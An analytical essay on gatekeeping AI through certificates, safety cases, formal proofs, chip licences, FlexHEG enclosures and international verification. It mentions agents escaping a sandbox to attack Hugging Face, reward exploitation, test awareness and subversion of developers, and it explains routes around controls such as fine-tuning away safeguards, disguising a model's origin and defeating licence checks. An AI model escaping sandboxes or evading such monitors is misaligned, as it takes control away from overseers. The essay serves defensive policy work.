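A forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes that GPUs refuse to load a model without a safety certificate. The proposal is aimed at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. The post concedes that nobody knows how to determine conclusively that a model is safe, and suggests checking whether it has been altered instead. If AI companies generally release models with reasonable safeguards, a GPU could load only the versions they published and refuse versions fine-tuned for malicious purposes.

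The post compares this with the certificates that websites use to encrypt their connections. Such a certificate mainly shows that the site's owner controls its address, so a fraudulent shop can obtain one too. Similarly, an "original" certificate would show that the published model was unaltered, but not that its safeguards were effective.

The rule would still block fine-tuning used to remove safeguards, which is a simple, cheap and effective attack. It would also block every adaptation in the hospital example. People with small GPUs often need a compressed model because the original won't fit, and companies fine-tune models to work with their own documents. Safety researchers sometimes have to remove a model's safeguards to find out how easily an attacker could. The post acknowledges that the rule would burden researchers and hobbyists, and suggests applying it only to dangerously powerful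 models, such as those at or above ASL-3, a level at which Anthropic requires stricter protections.

This exception would spare most hobbyists, but it makes the gate harder to build. Fine-tuning a dangerous model produces a file with a new hash, and nobody can tell from the hash that the file came from a dangerous model. If the gate lets unlisted models run because most are harmless, it admits this one too. If it refuses all unlisted models, the exception has no effect.

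The gate would need another way to tell which unknown models are powerful. It could count the weights, which is easy, but some small models are more capable than older, larger ones. It could also use fingerprinting, which is meant to identify a model's family even after somebody has altered the model. The fingerprinting paper mentioned earlier proposes a method that uses gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes. The gate could then keep a denylist of model families, refusing altered versions of those models and letting other unknown models run. Attackers would have a strong reason to look for changes that disguise a model's origin.

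A process for approving adapted versions could reduce the burden. Publishers might approve compressed versions themselves, and an outside body might test fine-tuned ones. Whether this is tolerable depends on how long approval takes. A company that updates its model twice a year could wait a week, but a researcher who makes 50 versions in a day couldn't. A data-centre operator could apply the rule only to its public service and let researchers use adapted models on isolated machines.

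### Prompts and tools

An approved model can behave very differently without any change to its weights. Suppose an operator approves a model to answer customers' questions and gives it instructions, known as a system prompt, to be polite and discuss only the company's products. Another team uses the same files but writes a prompt instructing the model to find security holes, and connects it to a command shell. The files still pass every hash and signature check, even though the model can now attack a computer.

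The operator could include the system prompt and the list of tools in the signed manifest, so that the approval covers the whole configuration and the second team can't use the first team's approval. The manifest can't cover users' later messages or the web pages the model reads, so prompt injection is still possible. An operator that controls the server can screen those messages and the model's answers, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't once other people run it on their own machines.

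## What could show that an AI system is safe to run

An operator who signs a model's weights, system prompt and list of tools has specified exactly what the approval covers, but still needs a reason to approve the system. Evidence about what the system will do can come from tests, a structured argument called a safety case, or a mathematical proof. Each can be wrong in a different way, and a proof is the only one a gate could check without relying on a person's judgement.

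### Tests before release

AI companies test a model by sending it harmful requests, by setting it dangerous tasks such as breaking into a computer, and by asking people to get around its safeguards. A passed test is direct evidence, but only about one occasion. Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of misbehaving on any request. The chance that it behaves well in all of *n* independent tests is

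(1 − *p*)ⁿ

which is below 5% if *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. An operator who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can therefore be fairly confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than three requests in 10,000. If the model then answers 100 million requests a day, the tests have not ruled out nearly 30,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests.

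The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use, shortly after its employees saw a long-running model fail in ways that existing tests had missed. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a related criticism from Anthropic, which argued in November that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request at first but help after the user rephrases it several times.

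Random testing has almost no chance of finding a hidden trigger. If a model writes insecure software only when a request contains a certain five-word phrase, and the words come from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^20 possible phrases to test.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power have used such arguments for a long time. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to AI and described four kinds of argument. For an agent that writes and runs code in a data centre, they would go roughly like this:

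- **Inability.** The agent isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, even if it tries.
- **Control.** The agent might be capable of it, but the sandbox and the monitoring would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** The agent could get past these controls, but it would not try to.
- **Deference.** Other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge the agent to be safe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that it could be enough to show that the systems of the time were unable to cause serious harm, and that much more dangerous systems would need arguments about safeguards or the system's own behaviour. Inability is now hard to argue for the strongest models of 2026, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The other two arguments are harder to support with tests, because a tester has to show that a system able to cause serious harm would not do so.

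A safety case helps show where an approval might be wrong. If the case depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, it is only about 77% likely to hold. Backup safeguards help, but less when they share weaknesses. Two monitors that each miss 5% of dangerous actions would together miss 0.25% if their mistakes were independent, but could miss nearly 5% if the same disguise fooled both.

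A safety case can also leave something out. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate, and that they usually concentrate on harm from intended use. Long argues that these steps raise unsolved scientific questions when the system is an advanced AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, got out of their sandbox through a package service. A safety case that treated the sandbox as the system and the service as part of its surroundings could have described the sandbox accurately and still missed this route.

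### OpenAI's conditions for training

In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts, so a badly designed reward can teach the model to cheat.

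OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed a general rule. It argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines don't cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, which describes several of the safeguards:

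- Staff and AI agents review the training tasks, and the grading penalises attempts to exploit them.
- The company measures whether the model recognises that it is in a test, and sets a threshold that blocks further progress.
- Recent versions of the model attack the sandbox, so that engineers can find and close gaps.
- Records of the agents' actions go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.
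- A live monitor can alert a person on call and automatically pause the run.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that following the guidelines in full would be a huge improvement but still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. He also worried about OpenAI's habit of listing risks. This is a serious problem, because a safety case that answers a list of dangers one by one, like a denylist, doesn't cover dangers missing from the list.

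The guidelines list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as the people who approve a run. All three work for the company that wants to train the model. In November, OpenAI brought in outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is to examine four claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions:

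1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they lack the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

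OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before it moved from research to internal use, and again before release. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's intentions, the review relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. At the end of the month, the company proposed a similar rule for the whole industry, requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The British government's AI Security Institute has taken a less strict position, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that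 the institute does not seek to mandate requirements.

A person has to read a safety case and decide whether the system is safe to run, however good the case is. The gate can check only that person's signature, so approval still depends on their judgement, although the safety case gives them much better grounds for it.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1996, the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee showed how a gate could check the evidence itself. Their paper, *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, dealt with packet filters. A network monitoring program may need only a few of the data packets that reach a computer. Letting the program put a small filter inside the operating system's kernel is faster than having the kernel copy every packet to the program. But code inside the kernel can overwrite anything, so it is risky to run a filter there when there is no reason to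 trust its author.

Necula and Lee's solution, proof-carrying code, works as follows:

1. The host (here, the kernel) publishes a safety policy. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area of memory, and may write only to the scratch area. It may never jump backwards, which guarantees that it finishes.
2. The supplier writes the filter, constructs a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
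3. The host goes through the filter's instructions and derives a logical formula from them. If the formula is true, the filter obeys the policy.
4. A small checker in the host tests whether the attached proof really proves that formula. If it does, the host loads the filter. If not, it refuses.

Suppose a filter picks out packets that use TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. On a common type of network, byte 23 of the packet shows the protocol, counting from zero. The filter first rejects any packet shorter than 24 bytes, then reads byte 23. For a packet of *n* bytes, the host has to know that this read stays inside the packet, so the formula is

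for every *n*, if *n* ≥ 24, then 0 ≤ 23 < *n*

The proof takes a line or two of arithmetic. If the author forgets the length test, the formula loses the condition "if *n* ≥ 24". It is then false, because a packet might have only ten bytes, so no valid proof exists.

Necula and Lee wrote several filters by hand and timed them. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took one to three milliseconds. The filters then ran faster than they did under rival methods that checked each filter as it ran.

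The host doesn't need a signature or the name of whoever wrote the filter. If an attacker alters the code on the way, the formula changes and the old proof will normally fail. If the proof still passes, the altered filter also obeys the policy. But the policy covers only memory and termination, so a filter that picks out the wrong packets would pass too.

Linux now does something similar with eBPF, which lets programs load small pieces of code into the kernel. The kernel analyses the code itself, so the supplier doesn't have to attach a proof. This is more convenient, but the analyser is large and complicated, and attackers have taken over the kernel by exploiting mistakes in it. Necula and Lee's checker could be much simpler because the supplier had already done the harder work of constructing the proof.

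### Why checking is easier than proving

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The proof's author has to choose the steps, while a checker only goes through them once and tests whether each one follows by its rule. With 20 plausible choices at each point, there are about 10^130 possible proofs of 100 steps, but checking any one of them takes 100 small tests. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that one widely used checker, for a system called Metamath, has only 300 lines of Python. Its running time grows in proportion to the proof's length.

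Authors find long proofs by dividing them into parts. If a search through all proofs of length *n* takes 2ⁿ attempts, a proof of length 2*n* takes 2²ⁿ, while two separate proofs of length *n* take only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For *n* = 20, that is about two million attempts instead of a trillion.

Cohen's impossibility result still applies, so the host will refuse some safe programs that nobody can prove safe. The supplier can often rewrite such a program to make its safety easier to prove.

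It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Even an AI system that its operator doesn't trust could write a program and its proof, because a correct checker would reject them if the proof were wrong.

### Accelerators that demand a proof

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, want to build AI safety on this property. In their plan, AI systems discover useful algorithms, and other AI systems turn them into programs with proofs of compliance. Accelerators would run only these programs. Governments would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the check, and society would agree on the standards. They compare this with drug regulation, in which a company must show that a drug is safe before selling it, except that the hardware would enforce the rule automatically. They would secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first,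 then the GPUs that run advanced AI.

The plan would exclude nearly all of today's AI. Tegmark and Omohundro write that powerful programs of this kind "will generally not be neural networks", whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. They call this view controversial. They argue that neural networks are valuable because they can learn. Training adjusts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the errors, which is far easier than searching through all possible programs. They add that once training has found a good algorithm, an ordinary program could carry it out just as fast.

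A language model could write that program directly, as a scientist can put knowledge into words. The authors worry that this may require an AI as intelligent as a person, which would be too late for the method to help. Alternatively, researchers could extract the algorithm from a trained network through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned it into a Python program, and his team then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. In 2024, Eric Michaud, Tegmark and others reported that such a tool had extracted programs for 32 of 62 simple tasks.

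These results make the idea more credible for tasks like addition, where a short, exact program exists. Nobody knows whether a short program could also reproduce a language model's ability to summarise a contract or fix a bug. If none can, the extracted program might be as large and unreadable as the network.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to safe control of highly capable AI. They cite a theorem by Kurt Gödel that any statement true in every case its assumptions allow has a proof. A safety property with no proof must therefore fail in some case, and a sufficiently capable attacker might find that case. But a computer with finite memory may have a safety property that can be proved only by checking every possible state, and that proof would be far too long for anyone to write. In that case, the lack of a known proof is poor evidence of a flaw.

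### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a broader programme with three components. David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse wrote it with 15 co-authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In their programme, a *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and others can check this certificate.

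This version leaves more room for neural networks. A network controlling a power grid, for example, could stay unverified if a separate gate checked each setting it proposed. The gate would use the world model to calculate whether any power line might overload. If the gate could not establish that a setting was safe, a simpler controller would take over. The guarantee can also be a probability, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of an overload each year. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency allocated £59 million to a research programme along these lines.

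Unlike a sandbox, this gate judges the physical consequences of an action, which requires an accurate model of the grid.

### Can anyone specify "harmless"?

A proof of safety needs an exact statement of what the system must not do, and nobody has written one for "harmless". Tegmark and Omohundro accept that requirements such as not driving humanity extinct are hard to formalise. They suggest starting with easier ones, such as preventing anyone from gaining access to a computer without valid credentials.

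That is a good place to start, but even this rule leaves a gap, because a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. A stricter rule might stop the thief but also lock out an employee on a new laptop. The proposal is for people to write the specifications, with AI helping to make sure nothing is missing. A reviewer would then have to notice anything the AI's suggestions left out.

### The model and the world

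Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that proofs work well for systems of symbols, such as software, but the real world can rarely be described as one. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules. Even if they did, a proof about a real situation would need more accurate data about its starting conditions than anyone could collect. Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification mostly dismiss these limits, which engineers have understood for decades.

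Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a machine that makes DNA, which they would have refuse to operate without a proof of safety. To prove that a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone, the supplier would need a reliable model of the human body. It would be far easier to prove that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list. But that proof would show only that the machine follows the list, so somebody would still have to vouch for the safety of the sequences on it.

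Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems a minor worry for a data centre, where a wrong assumption about a network card is much more likely to cause problems.

A prominent supporter of provable safety replied to Dickson, agreeing with most of the specific points but drawing a different conclusion. The supporter accepted that the slow adoption of formal methods is some evidence that they are difficult, but argued that AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics and that defenders will soon face much more capable attackers. The reply is reasonable about the work of proving, but it does less to answer the complaint about missing data, because a better mathematician can't deduce the state of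 a human body from incomplete measurements.

Others take a position in between. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* in October 2024, likes formal verification and favours a mix of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially overclaim. Anthropic's *Safety cases* calls a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible" and says a safety case would ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

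An attacker who can open an accelerator may be able to alter the hardware that checks the proof, or change the program after the check. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys, but they list a provable method of detecting every physical attack as an unsolved problem. They also note that an attacker could set off the sensors deliberately to disable the hardware.

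### What people and AI have verified

Proofs about ordinary software are well established, but they take a lot of work. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers in Australia verified in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, the proof had around 200,000 lines, and the project took roughly 20 person-years. Chip designers also use proofs, mostly for smaller parts of a design, and test the rest. In 2023, one team reported that a computer took 7.5 hours to prove that a method of dividing numbers was correct.

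Language models are making such proofs much easier to produce. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and others gave models a large set of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a system for the Rust language, and 27% in Lean, a proof system popular with mathematicians. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these problems were short exercises. Early in 2026, Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, reported a more realistic case, in which Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original file. The proof does not cover the version of zlib on most computers.

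Verified software can still fail. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of servers and found 16 bugs. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs had relied on false assumptions.

Neural networks are much harder to verify. Also in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of small networks that produce advice for aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each network had 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. Each neuron could be on or off, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

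Newer tools avoid going through the combinations by calculating a range for each neuron's value, but the ranges become too wide in deep networks. Suppose two neurons both copy a value between 0 and 1, so their difference is always zero. A tool that stores only the two ranges calculates that the difference could be anything from −1 to 1. Errors like this can grow from layer to layer until the result is useless. Better tools also track some of the relationships between neurons' values, which takes more computing.

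One of the largest networks in the annual competition for these tools is VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The tools try to prove only that small changes to the pixels of one particular photograph don't change its label. A language model with hundreds of billions of weights is more than a thousand times larger, and a proof that it never helps with a cyberattack would have to cover much more than small changes to a known input. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for 151 transformers, the type of network behind language models, but these were tiny networks trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The researchers found that understanding how a network worked led to shorter proofs, which supports Tegmark and Omohundro's interest in interpretability.

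For now, an operator could make better use of proofs by applying them to the small programs around a model. The proxy that restricts an agent's network connections is a good candidate because its requirement, "forward requests only to these five addresses", is easy to state exactly. A small verified replacement for the package service that OpenAI's agents exploited might have closed their route to the internet, but the proof would not show whether the packages were harmless.

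## Chips that refuse unapproved work

A verified proxy restricts an agent only while the operator keeps it running, and most other gates also depend on the operator's cooperation. But a government, a treaty body or a chip maker may want to bind an operator who would rather avoid the rules. That operator owns the building, has administrator rights on every server and can take the accelerators apart, so they can easily remove a check that runs as ordinary software.

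Researchers have therefore proposed putting the check inside the accelerator or in protected devices around it. Some proposals use a *licence* to determine whether a chip may run at all. Others use a *workload certificate* to show what a chip has run. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, determine whether a particular workload meets a rule, such as a limit on the computation used for one model.

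### Licences

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and keeps an allowance that determines how long it will go on working:

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its allowance to zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip's owner passes this number to the authoriser, the body that grants licences.
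3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number with its private key and sends the licence back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation the block performs lowers the allowance by one.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function until it receives another licence.

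If a thief steals 1,000 of these chips, their allowances return to zero when the thief unplugs them. Old licences don't help, because each block now generates a different number. Even if the authoriser had issued 36 trillion licences over five years, the chance that a new number matched an earlier one would be about 1 in 10^25. This protection doesn't require an "off" signal, which the thief could block by keeping the chips offline in a shielded room.

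Petrie proposes building many security blocks into each chip. To use a stolen chip, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the functions they control. This would reverse the usual situation, in which defenders must close every security hole and an attacker needs to find only one. The most common tools for editing individual circuits are too coarse for the tiny features of modern AI chips, and the attacker would need thousands of precise edits per chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100.

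Thousands of identical blocks could still share one design flaw, so Petrie recommends putting several different designs on each chip. One design uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy, and each licence must supply the 50 bits that the block's random number selects. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. Petrie estimates that the guessing would take about a year at one guess per second.

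That seems too optimistic if the attacker can get a new random number after each wrong guess, perhaps by restarting the chip. The attacker then has a three-in-four chance of getting each bit right, since half are known and half of the guesses at the rest succeed. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)^50, or about one in 1.8 million. At two seconds per attempt, 1.8 million attempts take about six weeks. A longer delay or more bits per licence would fix the problem.

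The authoriser's keys are another weak point. Anyone who steals them can license every chip, and destroying all the copies would disable every chip. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use the keys. Licences that last for days would keep a network failure from stopping a data centre.

A faster option is to change the firmware of existing accelerators so that they periodically need a licence. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that an attacker may be able to defeat this by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks the firmware's signature, making it accept altered firmware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, present licences as an option for less trusted operators, or for a future in which the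 risks of AI development justify them.

A security block counts operations but has no information about their purpose. A licensed chip's allowance falls in the same way whether the chip runs a hospital's model or one that plans cyberattacks. The authoriser approves an operator for a period of time, not a program. Petrie leaves licences for particular weights or approved workloads to future work.

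### Workload certificates

A workload certificate extends attestation from the software that a machine loads to the code and data of a whole job. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were working on such certificates in 2025. Petrie and Aarne outline EQTY's method, which goes roughly like this:

1. When a job starts, keys built into the host's processor and the accelerator sign a record of the software they have loaded, together with a new key for this session.
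2. Whenever the job loads more code or data, the session key signs a record of it.
3. The developer gives an auditor the logs, the software and the data.
4. The auditor checks that they match the signed records, then decides whether the job followed the rules.

For example, a developer might promise not to train a model on papers about dangerous viruses. The auditor could search the training data for such papers and use the signatures to confirm that the job used only this data. If the developer wanted to keep the data secret, a program inside the protected environment could do the search and sign a certificate containing only the result.

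The researcher Yonadav Shavit has proposed another kind of record, based on snapshots of the accelerator's memory taken at random moments. The hardware stores only hashes of the snapshots. In an audit, the developer has to produce the full snapshots, along with code and data that show how the model got from one to the next.

A certificate can't show that the developer ran nothing else. The developer could train a second model with software that keeps no records, and the first model's certificate would still be valid. To address this, Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing a chip's licence only if auditors have received evidence about its recent work. They also note that NVIDIA did not claim its protected environment could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and that the early version available in April 2025 worked on only one server at a time.

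Mithril demonstrated a related idea in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. A model's owner could let a borrower run the model on the borrower's own machines without revealing the weights, and could limit how much the borrower used it. The licence covered only that model, so the borrower's hardware could still run any other model.

### FlexHEG

Petrie and Aarne wrote their report for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which also funds research on guaranteed safe AI. Their design has two main parts. The *guarantee processor* is a small computer that monitors an accelerator and checks its work against a set of rules. The *secure enclosure* is a physical barrier that protects the equipment from tampering.

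In the strongest version, all data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor to reach the accelerator, so the guarantee processor can stop work that breaks a rule. One way to do this is to replace the accelerator's network card. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers.

Suppose the rule is that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A single accelerator performs much the same matrix multiplications in a permitted run as in a forbidden one, so the guarantee processors have to combine their counts:

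1. The operator restarts every accelerator, which clears its memory, and each guarantee processor sets its count to zero.
2. Each processor counts the operations that its own accelerator performs.
3. When an accelerator sends data to another, its processor attaches a list of all the accelerators that contributed, with the latest count for each.
4. The receiving processor merges this list with its own. If an accelerator is on both lists, it keeps the higher count.
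5. If the counts add up to more than 10^26, the processor halts the work.

A single running total would count some work twice. If accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The list gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

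An operator could still stop just below the limit, save the model, and load it again as if it were new data. To prevent this, the processors could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected the data or had recorded its hash some months earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 operations this way would take at least 30 months.

Other rules require the guarantee processor to recognise what kind of work the accelerator is doing. It could look for patterns in power use, memory and network traffic that are typical of forbidden work. An operator who knows the patterns could disguise forbidden work to avoid them, which is the usual weakness of a denylist. Alternatively, the operator could declare every operation, and the guarantee processor could check the declarations by repeating a random sample of the calculations. A Blackwell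 GPU has 192 processing units, and the guarantee processor would ideally be about as powerful as one of these units.

The closest equivalent to an allowlist is to limit access to the hardware to a framework with a restricted set of functions, so that some forbidden jobs are impossible to write. Researchers would have to adapt their work to the framework. Its designers would also have to consider whether permitted functions could be combined to do forbidden work, a problem the SL5 draft raises for signed operations.

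The rules can change. A guarantee processor might accept new rules if, for example, five of seven named parties had signed them. An operator who disliked the new rules could decline to install them, so Petrie and Aarne would again use licences, each specifying the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run.

### Protecting the hardware from its owner

A secure enclosure can either leave evidence of tampering or respond to it. Evidence is enough if inspectors visit regularly and the operator wants to avoid getting caught. An operator who no longer cares about getting caught could break the enclosure openly and use the accelerators without restriction. To stop such an operator, the enclosure has to disable the accelerators before the operator can reach them.

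For example, a fine wire mesh in the enclosure's wall could detect a drill, because cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance. The enclosure could then destroy the chip with a voltage surge from a capacitor, or with a small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperatures. A battery would keep the sensors working if somebody disconnected the power. False alarms would be expensive, since each one could destroy a working accelerator.

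Cooling makes the enclosure harder to build. An accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the barrier, and any opening may also let in a probe. A larger enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design, but accelerators sometimes fail, so engineers would have to either install spares in advance or open the enclosure to replace them. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, although the cost per device is hard to estimate.

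### Verification between rival states

Even a perfect enclosure would not help if one country suspected the other of hiding a flaw in the guarantee processor before sealing it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* recommends giving low priority to developing complex chips that both sides can trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades, without success beyond very simple chips. The design is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, and Cankaya published it partly to find its flaws.

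Suppose the United States and China agree to deploy only models on a joint allowlist, and one of them (the inspector) wants to check a data centre that belongs to the other (the operator):

1. A device called a network tap copies the traffic that enters and leaves a group of accelerators, including users' requests and the model's answers. The tap computes hashes of this traffic, and both countries receive the hashes.
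2. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it exactly, along with a record of which model handled each request.
3. Later, the inspector selects some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator feeds the matching traffic and the model into an isolated group of computers inside the data centre.
5. These computers confirm that the traffic matches the hashes, then run the model again on the same requests. If the operator declared the right model, the answers should be identical.
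6. The computers check whether the model is on the allowlist, and only the verdict leaves the building.

The operator can't make up a record after the inspector has chosen the sample, because the false record would have a different hash. An operator that can't produce a matching record fails the check.

The isolated group has at least three computer systems, one from each country and one from a third party, and no result leaves unless they agree. Both countries still have to trust the parts that connect these systems, so Cankaya limits those parts to simple optical components. These include a splitter, which copies a signal by joining glass fibres and can be inspected under a microscope, and a data diode, which lets light through in only one direction.

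As with fine-tuning, differences in rounding make it hard to repeat a calculation exactly. Cankaya proposes that the operator record the type of hardware, the software versions, how the accelerators divided the work, and how many requests they processed together, so that another computer could reproduce the rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but the program was slow.

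Checking a model against the allowlist is simple once the computers have identified it. It is harder to tell whether somebody used an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud. Cankaya suggests that another AI model could look for such uses in the sampled answers. That model could make mistakes, and prompt injections in the samples might manipulate it.

### How many records to check

The same arithmetic applies to random checks of records as to tests of a model before release. An inspector who checks 3,000 randomly chosen records has a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1% of all records. The same number is enough for a data centre of any size, so checking large ones stays inexpensive.

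The checks are unlikely to catch rare violations. If one record in a million is false, 3,000 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding one. The method therefore suits rules about activities that need a lot of computing, such as training a large model or offering one to millions of users. It would probably miss a single conversation in which an unapproved model helped to design a weapon.

Cankaya relies on deterrence to make up for some of this. An operator who cheats in secret has to avoid detection every time, and will be deterred if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. But a mismatch might also come from a faulty chip or a bug, which a cheater could use as an excuse. The two countries would have to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

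Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated computers. Such a proof shows that somebody carried out a calculation correctly without revealing secret inputs, such as the weights. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take about four weeks on one GPU, or a little over three hours on 200. However, these proofs use whole numbers and don't yet reproduce an accelerator's rounding exactly.

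### Prevention or later detection

Licences can prevent unapproved use, and so can FlexHEG if the guarantee processor can halt the accelerator. Workload certificates and MIRI's design only reveal a violation afterwards. Detection within a few days may be soon enough for other countries to respond to a training run that lasts months, but it is too late for a cyberattack that takes an hour.

A faulty security block can stop a legitimate business, whereas a faulty network tap leads to an investigation. A mechanism that can shut down chips also gives power to whoever controls it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), advises caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

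Detection can work with chips that have already been sold, because a network tap goes on the cables outside the server, whereas a security block has to be part of the chip's original design. Inspectors can also re-examine old records with better software, so a cheater could be caught by methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Hidden chips and hidden work

All these mechanisms fail if the operator has another data centre that nobody knows about. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into checking declared work and searching for undeclared work. They describe six approaches that could reinforce each other: security features in chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The approaches that rely on people need no new technology, so they could begin soonest. Their effectiveness is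 hard to predict, because someone who helped build a secret data centre might report it or might stay silent out of loyalty.

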